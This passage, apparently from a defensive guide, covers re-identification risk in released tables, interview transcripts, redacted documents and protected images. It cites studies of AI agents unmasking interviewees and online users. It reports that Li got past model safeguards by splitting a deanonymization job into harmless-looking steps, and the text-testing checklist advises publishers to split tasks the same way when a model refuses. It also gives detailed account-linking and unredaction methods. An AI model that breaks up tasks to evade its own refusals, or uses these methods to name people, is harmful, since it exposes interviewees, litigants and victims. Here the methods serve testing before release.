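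El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) later published a correction disclosing that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics and that all four authors had consulted on de-identification. These interests are relevant, but they don't undermine the main finding that most of the famous failures happened because the data wasn't anonymized properly. Anyone can check that finding against the published attacks.

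El Emam's argument was weaker for large sets of behavioural data. He estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) found that his method assumes everyone who isn't unique has exactly one double, which always yields the lowest possible estimate. When they tested it on real phone data with two known points, using a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that 30% of a million would be unique, but the true share was about 70%. Their own model suggests that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. That figure depends heavily on the model, since the lowest value they could prove, under mild assumptions, was 22%, though even this would be far too high for a public release.

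### What past attacks can say about future ones

The 0.013% figure is not a reliable forecast for a hospital that follows Safe Harbor. It comes from two successes, so chance alone could have made it several times higher or lower. Even at that rate, 1,300 people would be re-identified in a release of ten million records. More importantly, a count of past attacks reflects how much attackers wanted to do, as well as what they could do. The review counts Weld's case as one success in 135,000 because Sweeney was looking for one man, but she could have used the same voter list to look for many of his neighbours.

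El Emam and colleagues calculate overall risk by multiplying the chance that someone tries by the chance that the attempt succeeds. They note that a low chance of success discourages people from trying. That is less reassuring when an attempt costs only a few dollars, as it did for Lermen and colleagues. An attacker who pays $4 a record and succeeds once in a hundred attempts spends $400 for each name, which may be worthwhile if the records are valuable enough.

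Part of the low rate should last, however, because many people share the same birth year and sex. In an area with 20,000 people and ages evenly spread over 80 years, about 125 people share each combination. If the table has no other usable columns, a guess has a 1 in 125 chance of being right. But a medical table always has other columns, and Safe Harbor lets publishers keep most diagnoses. Rocher and colleagues mention an earlier study in which diagnosis codes, together with birth year, sex and ethnicity, could single out patients. Whether attackers can use those columns depends on what they can find out about people's illnesses, and past rates are weak evidence of that.

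A measured rate is best read as a minimum for that table, because later attackers can use nearly everything earlier ones had, as well as whatever has appeared since.

### Checks before release

Someone preparing to publish a table can run most of the following checks with ordinary software.

1. For each column, write down who else might hold the same fact beside a name, at any time while the content stays sensitive. Include neighbours, employers and relatives as well as databases. Treat every plausible column as a quasi-identifier, and assume that genetic data and faces will stay matchable for life. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (2026) offers a grading method drawn from published attacks, which is a useful start but can't include attacks that nobody has tried.
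2. Count how many records share each combination of quasi-identifiers, and look for groups in which everyone has the same sensitive value. Then repeat the count without each column in turn, to see which ones do the most damage. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, a program matched 94.9% of adults in a US survey from their activity recordings and demographic details. When the researchers cut the demographics to age and sex, it matched 32%.
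3. Estimate how many people are unique in the population, not just in the table. The model by Rocher and colleagues does this. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* (2022) describes another approach, which builds an artificial population from the table, draws a sample from it and counts how often a match would be correct.
4. Compare the table with everything already published about the same people, including earlier versions. Columns that are safe in one release may not be safe in two.
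5. Attack the table. Choose people whose records are known, give a matching program and an AI agent a few facts about each, make some of the facts wrong, and measure recall and precision. Include people who aren't in the table, to see whether the attack names someone anyway. Run the agent on a machine under the publisher's control, so that the test doesn't itself disclose the data.
6. Repeat the attack with more facts than anyone is likely to have today, and note how many it takes before most matches succeed. If four are enough, as with the phone records, removing a few columns is unlikely to save the table.

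A publisher whose table fails the test can release totals instead of rows, although totals can also reveal individual records, as a reconstruction of US census records showed. Or it can keep the rows private and let approved researchers work on them under supervision. *What is the patient re-identification risk*, a 2025 review of health research, found no published method for re-identifying people when the host prevents linking to other data and strictly controls access.

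## Testing interviews, posts and other free text

Almost anything a speaker mentions in an interview may help to identify them, such as an unusual instrument or the month a project ended. These details aren't sorted into columns that a publisher could drop or make coarser, and the publisher can't know which of them already appear online next to a name.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI system had asked people how they use AI at work. The system asked each of the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project from first idea to final result. Anthropic redacted some details, including names and publication titles.

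One day later, Li told Anthropic that some of the scientists were identifiable. Li had used one language model to pick out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work, and another, with web search, to look for publications that fitted each description. The second model rated its confidence in every candidate, and Li repeated the search until it produced no new "very high" ratings. Seven transcripts received that rating, and Li accepted six after comparing them with the publications by hand. Some of the six led to a thesis, which identifies the interviewee because it has only one author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a small group. The seventh interviewee's paper was apparently still under review, but the model had found earlier work by much the same team.

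Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The models' safeguards didn't stop these attempts because Li split the job into steps that look harmless on their own, such as finding a paper that matches a description.

Some of the scientists had admitted doubting their technical skills or had criticized their collaborators. Others had described uses of AI that their institution or a journal might not allow. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the consent terms on the dataset's page, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. The participants' consent matters, but probably few of them could judge which remarks a search agent could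 use to identify them, especially as the interviewer's follow-up questions kept drawing out more detail.

In February 2026 Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists, chosen because they had talked about past research. The agent named 11 people. In two cases the transcript contradicted the named person's academic record, so the researchers counted nine as correct, a precision of 82%. They add that nobody can fully verify this figure or Li's, because Anthropic has not published the true names. Ko and colleagues also confirmed six scientists, but can't tell whether they are the same six that Li found, because neither team disclosed identities.

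Li and a colleague later searched for all 1,250 interviewees (Wen and Li, 2026, *AgentDoxx*). The first pass produced 124 confident answers, but in 60 of them the model had only found the published dataset. They then repeated the search up to four times for each person the model had named, and kept a match only if the same name came up at least three times. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repeating the search filters out lucky guesses, but not errors that the model makes every time.

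To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The five best model set-ups each identified the person behind 47 or 48% of the interviews. Professors were much easier to find than actors, because web pages list a professor's employer, field and publications together. Everyone in the test had public web pages, so the rate for ordinary interviewees should be lower. When the right name appeared in the search results, the models picked it 91% of the time. Most failures therefore came from not finding the right page, which will happen less often as search tools improve and more pages go online.

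### Matching accounts in four stages

Lermen and colleagues got firmer figures from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They chose 338 users whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, which give their names and careers. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person, for $1 to $4 per profile. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. This is a recall of 67% at 90% precision. The same approach identified only 25% of 36 people who had asked for career advice on Reddit, since many had written about their work in general terms.

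It is hard to tell how much of an agent's success comes from the search engine it uses. The researchers therefore also built a system that compares two fixed sets of profiles without searching the web. It works in four stages:

1. Extract. A model reads a person's posts and summarizes whatever might identify them, such as their city, occupation, hobbies and past employers.
2. Search. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. The system can then quickly pick out the 100 candidates closest to the target.
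3. Reason. A cheap model chooses the best of the 100 or declines to choose, and a stronger model checks the chosen pair in detail.
4. Calibrate. The stronger model states how confident it is, and the attacker discards every answer below some threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer answers, and more of them are right.

The researchers gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and had it search about 89,000 Hacker News users for the matching accounts. For comparison, they adapted the method from the Netflix study to lists of employers, cities and skills. At 99% precision, the older method had a recall of 0.1%. The new system reached 4.4% with the search stage alone and 45.1% with the reasoning stage added. Recall at this threshold depends on very few errors, because 99% precision allows only four or five wrong matches alongside about 445 correct ones. The paper's separate analysis of pool sizes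 gives a recall of 33% for the full pool at the same precision, so the exact figure is not very stable.

Recall at 90% precision changes less. It fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. A line fitted to these and other measurements gives

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log<sub>10</sub>(number of candidates),

so every tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points. For a million candidates the line predicts 45%. In another test, the researchers split the histories of Reddit users into two parts a year apart and matched the halves. There the prediction for a million candidates is about 35%, again at 90% precision. It is an extrapolation from pools of at most 10,000, and the researchers warn of large margins of error.

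### When most people have no match

In these tests every target had a matching account somewhere in the pool. In practice an attacker often can't know whether the person they are looking for has an account on the site at all, and any name the system gives for someone who has none is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision. It uses four quantities:

- π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool.
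- T, the true match rate, is the share of those targets whom the system matches correctly. This is the same as recall.
- F, the false match rate, is the share of those targets whom it matches to the wrong person.
- A, the false alarm rate, is the share of targets without a match for whom it names somebody anyway.

Precision is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)A)

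Suppose, for illustration, that T is 0.40, F is 0.03 and A is 0.02. The table shows what happens with 1,000 targets.

| Targets who have a match | Correct answers | Wrong person, though a match exists | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 400 | 30 | 0 | 93% |
| 100 (one in ten) | 40 | 3 | 18 | 66% |
| 10 (one in a hundred) | 4 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 17% |

The system performs equally well in all three rows, but in the last one about five of every six identifications it makes are wrong. A published success rate is therefore of little use for judging a release's risk without an estimate of how many of the release's subjects an attacker could find at all.

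An attacker can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their system still had a recall of about 9% at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. This result is weakly supported because, by their formula, it requires a false alarm rate of about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 targets without a match, far too few to measure a rate that low. If the true rate were one in 5,000, precision would fall to about 4%.

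People who want to hide are probably harder to find than test subjects who had linked their own accounts. The researchers still expect a similar rate of wrong guesses for them, because a well-calibrated system should give no answer when a profile is vague. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on people who are really hiding, since their true names are unknown.

The models may also have remembered some of these accounts from training. The researchers think memory can't be the whole explanation, because the results improved when the models spent longer reasoning. They suspect that most training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. But for someone whose text is already public, it makes no difference whether the attacker's model relies on reasoning or memory.

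### Naming an author from memory

Earlier methods for identifying authors by style counted features such as common short words and needed samples of each candidate's writing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could identify an author without those samples by showing it a single text and asking who wrote it, with no web search or list of candidates.

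Their largest collection was 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had been public. One of the researchers had helped run the conference, and only he handled the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. In a sample of 2,000, its success rate rose from 55% to 76% when it also had the conference's public list of reviewers.

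This is a very simple form of retroactive defeat. The reviewers wrote in 2020 and expected to stay anonymous to the people whose papers they reviewed. Any of those people who kept a copy of the reviews they received can now paste it into a model that didn't exist at the time, and the conference can't do anything about those copies.

Success depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments overall. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for those who hadn't posted there. Given only a reviewer's name, the model also rated how familiar the name was on a scale from 0 to 3. It later identified 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3 and none by people it had rated 0.

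A low rating is reassuring only for now. At its highest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 38% of the comments from Reddit users it had learned a little about, compared with 8% at its lowest. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, scored 17% on the full set of Reddit comments, about half the newer model's score. People who have published a lot can't reduce their exposure by deleting their posts, because existing models have already learned from them.

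The results don't show how much of the models' success comes from style. Their explanations refer to both wording and content, and content is sometimes the stronger clue. Among reviews from journals that publish them, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of those that didn't. Whether the clues come from style or content matters to anyone publishing a text, because rewording it changes the style but leaves most of the content.

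### Rewriting as a defence

Desai and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning, then tested whether Opus 5.5 and a Google model could still identify the author. For a set of private reviews contributed by researchers, the success rate fell from about 41% to 15%. For scientific papers, Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 35% to 31%. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to the model, Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 32 before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

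*I Am No One* (2026) proposes a more targeted method, which profiles the author's style and uses the profile to decide what to neutralize. The paper also gives an example of a text that kept traces of its author's style after being rewritten using differential privacy. The new method is meant to defeat programs that attribute texts to authors. Like the noise that Fawkes adds to photographs, it has to work against programs that nobody has written yet, and success against a current one is weak evidence that it will.

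Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 of their artificial interviews, each of which at least one model had identified. The table shows the share of these interviews that 12 model set-ups identified with each defence applied.

| Treatment | Average | Best single set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 97% |
| Mask names of people, places and organizations | 62% | 85% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 46% | 66% |
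| Cut the passages that attacks tend to rely on | 35% | 56% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34% | 57% |

The last column matters more to a publisher because an attacker can choose the best model. Masking names, the usual practice, does little because an interview can identify someone by describing a job, a project and a date, even if it names nothing. Adding false details works better, but it damages the data, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details may also lead an attacker to an innocent person.

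Instructing the models to protect privacy brought the average down to 22%, the lowest figure in the study. This helps a company that runs a model for others, but not a publisher, because whoever downloads the file writes the model's instructions.

### Clinical letters

Medical text gives more reason for optimism. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, tested 15 programs that detect names and other identifiers on texts including 400 German hospital discharge letters and 58,636 e-mails. They recommend running 13 of them together and replacing whatever any one flags. On the letters, this missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but it also flagged about 13% of the words that weren't identifiers, and 38% in the e-mails.

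In one attack on the result, the researchers tried to recognize people across e-mails from the words around their names. The attack ranked the right person first 72% of the time in the original text and 0.9% after the replacement, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on labelled examples. In a summary for general readers, Maier (2026) concluded that replacing identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe" if the set of detectors is large enough, and advised publishers to put their effort into finding every identifier. The e-mail results support this advice, because the number of real names left in the text rose from 152 to 1,816 when the researchers replaced only what at least two programs had flagged.

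The evidence that the letters would withstand an attack is weaker. The real names had already been removed, so the researchers had to insert invented ones, which may be easier to detect than the misspellings and nicknames in real files. The attack that worked well on the original e-mails identified only 2.7% of people in the letters before any replacement, so its failure afterwards is little evidence that replacement protects them. The researchers left the dates in, and warn that these can identify people. The nameless cyclist who broke a hip would still be recognizable from the admission date and the newspaper report. The researchers also did not test an agent with web search.

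A detector's score also depends on the list of correct answers used to grade it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that a language model, given a prompt written for a particular institution, found patient identifiers missing from both the detectors' output and the list of correct answers.

Even so, a discharge letter may be safer than an interview with a scientist, because scientists have usually published the work they describe in interviews, while few patients publish details such as their blood pressure. The letter's protection therefore depends less on the attacker's skill than on what patients, relatives and newspapers put online. A patient who later writes about a rare illness under their own name can make an old letter identifiable.

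The choice of replacement for a name can also affect how easily a model identifies the person. In a collection of news and other texts, Maier and colleagues gave a language model ten candidate names for a hidden person. It chose correctly 63% of the time when a label such as "person" replaced the name, but 29% when an invented name did. They suspect that the model had memorized the original text and that the invented name led it to wrong answers. For the clinical letters, which few models can have been trained on, both figures were close to chance. The advantage of invented names may not last, because an attacker who knows about the substitution can replace every name with a label.

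### Testing text before release

Unlike the researchers who attacked the Anthropic transcripts, a publisher usually knows who the speakers are, so it can tell which matches are right.

1. Run several detectors and hide whatever any of them flags. Plant extra names in the text beforehand, including nicknames and misspellings, and count how many survive. Count the people and documents affected as well as the words, and score each language separately. In the mixed collection, the 13 programs together caught 99% of the names of people in English but only 88% in Arabic.
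2. Ask the strongest available model how well it knows each speaker, giving only the name. In a separate session, show it the text without the name and ask who the speaker is. Anyone the model knows well needs more protection than a routine redaction gives.
3. Give the text to agents with web search. Use several models, run each more than once, and treat a speaker as exposed if any run finds them. If a model refuses, split the task into harmless-looking steps, as Li did. Use services that don't keep or train on the text, and bear in mind that the agent's queries will reveal parts of it to the search company.
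4. Add some interviews with invented people and count how often the agents name somebody anyway. This gives the false alarm rate, which the publisher can put into the precision formula with an estimate of how many speakers are findable. Low precision makes an attack less useful, but it also means that more bystanders get the blame for what a speaker said.
5. Read the queries behind each successful search to see which details gave the speaker away, and remove or generalize those details. The opening answer is a good place to start, since in the artificial interviews by Wen and Li it contained nearly half of the personal details that came up. Then repeat the whole test, because the agent may find another route.
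6. Give the agents help that a later attacker might have. For scientists, this could be the drafts of papers they haven't published yet, which would probably have settled Li's seventh case. A full list of participants and the model's highest reasoning setting are also worth trying.
7. Check whether the edited text can still answer the questions for which the interviews were collected. If it can't, leave out the exposed speakers or let researchers read the originals under supervision. Tell the speakers the results before asking for their consent, since someone who hears that an agent found them in three attempts out of five can make a much better decision than someone who has only heard that the transcript will be anonymous.

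## Testing a redacted document

The publisher of an interview can paraphrase it. A court or ministry that releases a record usually has to leave the wording alone and hide only certain passages, which is called redaction. An attacker can recover a hidden passage in four situations:

- Covered text: somebody drew a black box over the words but left them in the file.
- Blurred or pixelated text: the letters are unreadable, but the smudge that replaced them still depends on what they were.
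- A telltale gap: the words are gone, but the space they occupied has kept its exact width, which rules out most alternatives.
- Revealing context: the words are gone and the gap is uninformative, but the rest of the page or an outside source suggests what they were.

Copying text out from under a box takes no skill, so a stronger model gives the attacker no advantage. In the other three situations, the attacker has to guess the redacted text, and stronger models guess more accurately.

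### Covered text and the Epstein files

A PDF normally stores its words as text, and a rectangle drawn over them is a separate object, so anyone can select the blackened area, copy it and paste the words into another program.

This happened in December 2025 with the files on Jeffrey Epstein, the sex trafficker who died in US custody in 2019. A law signed in November required their publication, and the Department of Justice (2025) told Congress on 19 December that it was complying. Within days, social media users were recovering redacted passages by copying and pasting them. One passage, from a civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate, alleged large payments to witnesses (Washington Times, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* reports that a reporter's attempt also worked.

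The exposed text came from older court documents, such as an exhibit to a complaint against JPMorgan Chase, in which black boxes covered the words without removing them. The department replied that the redactions dated from the original court filings and that it had "reproduced the documents as we had them". The flaw was therefore already there when the exhibits were first released. *A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025) examined the main release of 4,085 PDFs, some of them closely, and concluded that the department's own redactions were done correctly. The department later took some Epstein files down for further redaction, but this does not affect copies that people have saved.

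A later release showed victims' names and faces and complete bank account numbers without redaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *Sloppy redactions in Epstein files leave uncensored nudes in*. In an NPR interview that Michigan Public (2026) also published, Annie Farmer, one of Epstein's accusers, described lists of 50 names with only one hidden.

Redactions commonly cover text without removing it. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023) tested 11 popular redaction tools and found that two left the text in place. They also searched an archive of about ten million US court documents and found 6,541 redacted names that anyone could still copy.

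### Blurred and pixelated text

Pixelation lays a grid over the text and fills each cell with its average colour. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Neither process can simply be reversed, because many different pictures produce the same averages. However, very few of them show readable text.

Suppose someone pixelates a four-digit code in a screenshot. An attacker can identify the font and size from visible text nearby, make a picture of each of the 10,000 possible codes, pixelate them all with the same grid and look for the closest match. There are usually enough possible patterns for every candidate to look different. A word that covers eight cells, each with 256 possible shades of grey, has 256<sup>8</sup>, or about 18 billion billion, possible patterns, which is far more than the number of English words. The attacker can also test longer passages without trying every possible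 text, because each cell depends only on the few letters beneath it. They can work from left to right and drop guesses as soon as they stop fitting.

Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016) improved on this matching in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction* by using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method then common in speech recognition. Their program slides a narrow window across the pixelated text. It has learned from sample text which letters produce which patterns and which letters tend to follow one another, and it picks the sequence that best fits both. It pixelates blurred text first, then proceeds the same way.

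On clean images with small cells, plain matching did as well as the new program, but the new program was better in hard cases. It produced readable text from images damaged by the harshest JPEG compression, and it recovered English sentences in an 18-point font from under a 24-point grid, where plain matching failed. It could recover the sentences because it used information about which letters tend to follow which in English to make up for detail missing from the image. That was its only information about English, whereas a current language model can also predict which name or diagnosis would make sense in the sentence.

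Models that read images as well as text could also take over the manual part of the attack, such as identifying the font and the grid. *VCR* (2024) tested such models on restoring partly covered words from the visible slivers and the surrounding context, and they did much worse than people. Image models have improved since then, but they may still invent letters when asked to sharpen pixelated text. The attacker can check for such errors by pixelating the model's answer and comparing it with the original redaction.

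### The width of the gap

A solid black bar leaves no pattern to match, but it is usually as wide as the words it replaced, and in most fonts letters differ in width. Bland and colleagues report that in Times New Roman, "Parker" and "Cohen" are equally wide, while "Baker" is about a millimetre narrower at 12 points. A gap that fits "Parker" therefore rules out "Baker" but not "Cohen".

The visible letters can also give clues to a redacted name. When Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, it corrects small errors in the position of letters, and the errors build up from left to right along the line. The letters in the name may therefore shift a later letter sideways by a tiny fraction of a millimetre. Most of the redaction tools that Bland and colleagues tested delete the name but leave the surrounding letters exactly where they were.

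To measure the leak, researchers simulated redactions of surnames in newspaper text. The attacker lists every surname that would produce exactly the same page, then picks the most common one. The table shows how often that guess was right for text in a 10-point font.

| Font | Width of the gap only | Width and letter positions (Word 2007–2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman | 28% | 59% |
| Arial | 28% | 58% |
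| Calibri | 66% | 81% |

Fonts in which every letter has the same width, such as Courier, leak only the number of letters. Redacted numbers are fairly safe from this attack because digits are nearly always equally wide.

Names were much harder to recover from real documents. Bland and colleagues tried to identify 769 redacted names in documents from freedom-of-information requests and US inspectors general, using a list of about seven million possible entries. They narrowed only three names to a single candidate, and for more than half, nothing on the list fitted. In the freedom-of-information documents, the median number of candidates per name was 494.

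Court files in which the covered name was still readable made it possible to check the method. Whenever the true name was on the list, it was among the candidates. In one case 210 names fitted, and the right one was only the 127th most common. Picking the most common name would have failed there, so an attacker would have needed some way to use the document's content. In 2022 Bland and colleagues found language models too imprecise for this. In March 2024 Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* pointed to first results from models that guessed words from the size of the black box.

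An attacker can combine the width of a redaction with its context to narrow down the hidden text. Suppose a company report blacks out an employee's surname, and the attacker has a list of 10,000 possible surnames. Suppose also that the width of the gap sorts them into about 400 groups. This is realistic even for a page turned into an image, because Bland and colleagues found that 235,560 names fell into 377 widths on average at 600 dots per inch. The attacker is left with 10,000 ÷ 400 = 25 names on average, although more will remain if the surname has a very common width.

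A language model can then rank the 25 surnames by how well they fit the report. Suppose it infers from the surrounding paragraph that the person is a woman in the finance department, and the company's website lists 300 such women, all with different surnames. The chance that none of the other 299 has a surname of the same width is (1 − 1/400)<sup>299</sup>, or about 47%. So the attacker can name her with certainty almost half the time, although neither the context nor the width of the gap would identify her alone.

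### Guessing from context

If a publisher also hides the width, the attacker has only the context. Researchers have studied this most closely in court rulings, because many European courts publish rulings without names while newspapers print the names of some of the same people.

*Anonymity at Risk* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested language models on 7,673 rulings from 2019 by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. Only the court knew the true names, so it checked the guesses. Only two models, both small and trained on legal text, identified anyone, and they identified the same person. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, was tested on only the 50 most promising rulings and answered each time that the person did not appear in the text. That may reflect its training to protect privacy more than a lack of ability, since it gave at least part of the right name for 71% of people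 in masked Wikipedia biographies.

The researchers then supplied the missing information for seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand. They put the relevant newspaper articles into a searchable collection with about 1,000 unrelated ones. GPT-4 now identified five of the seven people, though it gave the full name in only one case. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it can't give a rate for Swiss courts, but it shows that GPT-4 could combine clues from several articles once it had them. Nyffenegger and colleagues judged the risk minimal "for now" in the vast majority of cases and urged courts to repeat such tests regularly. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still relied on their study when it described the risk to well-anonymized Swiss rulings as low.

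An often-quoted Swiss figure looks far worse, but it concerns the identification of drug companies and their products. Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* reports that researchers in Zurich lifted the anonymity of 84% of the judgments they studied in under an hour by linking databases. Those judgments were appeals over the official prices of medicines, according to EDV-Gerichtstag's *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz* (2022). Public registers list drug companies and their products in detail, which is rarely true of a private defendant.

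A later test, in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), used 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A small model filled in each masked passage using a library of documents. With court summaries, legal reports and invented news articles in the library, it restored about 7% of direct identifiers, such as names, and 16% of indirect ones, such as dates and places. With the original judgments in the library, it restored 81% and 55%. A version of the model trained to reason at length did better than the ordinary version mainly when the originals were available, so the attack depended more on the documents the model could look up than on its reasoning ability.

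*Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) reports a test in which six people tried to identify the people in ten German verdicts, chosen because they contained many risky details. They spent up to 35 minutes on each verdict and correctly identified no private person. They also made many false matches, including one to a press report of a similar accident whose date was exactly one month off. A few attempts succeeded on a separate set of 17 verdicts from more prominent cases, mostly because newspapers had covered the case.

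Most litigants, then, are protected because nobody has written about them. The protection is weakest for people whose cases made the news. Nyffenegger and colleagues mention at least 18 requests in Switzerland over a decade from convicts who wanted to change their names after being recognized. Neither test on court rulings let a leading model search the live web. The agents that Wen and Li tested could search it, which is how they could still identify interviewees after their names were masked. Courts should expect current agents to do better than GPT-4 did in 2023 on any case with press coverage.

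### Redaction that lasts

Withholding documents has a drawback too, because the public loses access to them. In 2021 German courts published barely 1% of their rulings, perhaps partly because they feared liability for poor anonymization. In July 2026 Germany's freedom-of-information commissioners endorsed AI tools for anonymizing rulings because the tools could widen public access (Konferenz der Informationsfreiheitsbeauftragten, *KI-Instrumente zur Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen weiterentwickeln!*, 2026). The following steps make redaction much harder to undo, but each makes the document less useful to readers who need it.

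1. Delete the words in the source document, before making the PDF. Look for every mention, including nicknames and job titles. In heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Evert recalls a program that overlooked a witness called Wiese throughout a judgment because "Wiese" doesn't look like a typical name. She doubts that a person rereading the result would catch the few names left. Even a program that finds 99% of identifiers would leave at least one in about 39% of documents with 50 identifiers each, if its misses were random. The reader loses the hidden passage, and also some assurance that the publisher changed nothing else.

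2. Build a new file from the edited text. A PDF can store later changes on top of the original version, so saving the old file again may preserve what the editor deleted. Wyatt found a hidden record in the Epstein files that named the software used to process them, which was harmless but shows how easily such leftovers survive. A clean file is not enough by itself. An Australian Government test of Adobe Acrobat looked for many kinds of hidden data, but as Bland and colleagues point out, it overlooked letter positions. Publishers who turn the pages into images make them unsearchable and useless to a blind reader's software. Text recognition after the redaction can restore some of this, though in at least one of the Epstein files it produced garble.

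3. Put the same short placeholder, such as "[REDACTED]", in every gap and let the rest of the line move. In the company example, this takes the attacker from 25 names back to 10,000. But page and line references to the original may no longer work, and readers can't tell whether a gap hides one name or a whole paragraph, or whether two gaps hide the same person. Labels such as "Witness A" keep people apart, but also let an attacker collect everything about Witness A. Initials are a poor compromise. Evert cites an experiment by Deuber, Keuchen and Christin in which 54 law students attacked 50 German decisions, and initials featured in successful attacks almost four times as often as complete omissions. Invented names read more naturally, but may lead someone to an innocent person.

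4. Generalize the surrounding facts. Evert's attackers worked out a city from the rent levels in one verdict, and an insurance company from the format of a reference number. An editor can replace an exact date with a year or a job title with a broad occupation. This is the most damaging step for the reader, because the revealing details may be what the case is about. A tenancy ruling without the rents is little use to another tenant. A model can suggest changes, but a person should check them. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), human judges found false information in 13% of the passages that the paper's own method had rewritten.

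5. Attack the finished file. Try copying text from every gap, then ask the strongest available model for ranked guesses at each one. Run it once with web search and once with a list of likely names, which an insider would have. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) suggests having a model write many complete versions of the passage and seeing how much they differ. If they keep arriving at the same name, the context is too revealing. An old attacker proves little. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that a model recovered less than a tenth of the hidden text, but that model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024. As with interviews, repeat the attack after each fix. *RedacBench* (2026) found that this kind of repeated redaction against a simulated attacker distinguished stronger models from weaker ones,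 while simply masking words seemed to have reached its limit. Each round delays publication and may remove something else that the reader wanted.

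## Testing watermarks and protective noise in published media

Protective noise and watermarks add a faint pattern to a file that people don't notice but a computer can detect. Noise misleads AI models, while a watermark helps a detector trace the file's origin. Nobody can update either one on copies that have already been published.

### How protective noise works

Most facial recognition systems contain a feature extractor, a program trained to turn photos of the same person into similar lists of numbers. To name the person in a new photo, the system looks for the stored photo with the closest list. Fawkes slightly changes a photo's pixels so that an extractor produces misleading numbers. If a company collects only such photos of a woman, it stores the wrong numbers under her name, and an ordinary picture of her from a security camera will probably match somebody else. Because the company's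 extractor is unknown in advance, Fawkes makes changes designed to fool available extractors, in the hope that the same changes will fool the company's.

Glaze applies this idea to art. To imitate a living illustrator, someone can fine-tune an image generator on a few of her pictures. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) proposed that artists add a "style cloak" to each picture before posting it, so that the generator learns the wrong style. The Glaze website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to people but that a model treats as an abstract painting in the manner of Jackson Pollock. Nightshade, from the same group, tries to corrupt the training itself, so that the model links a style to unrelated things. People had downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times by 2025, according to the project page of LightShed, a program that attacks both.

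### Waiting for a better model

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested their argument that the user of Fawkes must commit first while the company can wait. They used photos of 530 celebrities, twenty of whom served in turn as the protected user. Every photo that this user was supposed to have posted carried the noise, which is more than most real people could manage. The noise worked against an ordinary extractor, which misidentified unprotected users 8% of the time and protected users 55 to 77% of the time, depending on the tool.

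A company that knows about the tool can defeat it without waiting. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so the company can run them on photos of other people and train its extractor to produce the same numbers with and without the noise. When the researchers did this, protected users became no harder to recognize than anyone else. The researchers also trained a program to spot protected photos with a precision and recall of 99.8%, so the noise could draw attention to the people who use it.

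A company can defeat Fawkes by switching to a newer extractor, even if it has never heard of Fawkes. The original version, from July 2020, fooled only the extractor it was designed against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, fooled several common extractors but not MagFace, a more recent method. LowKey fooled MagFace but not an extractor that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI.

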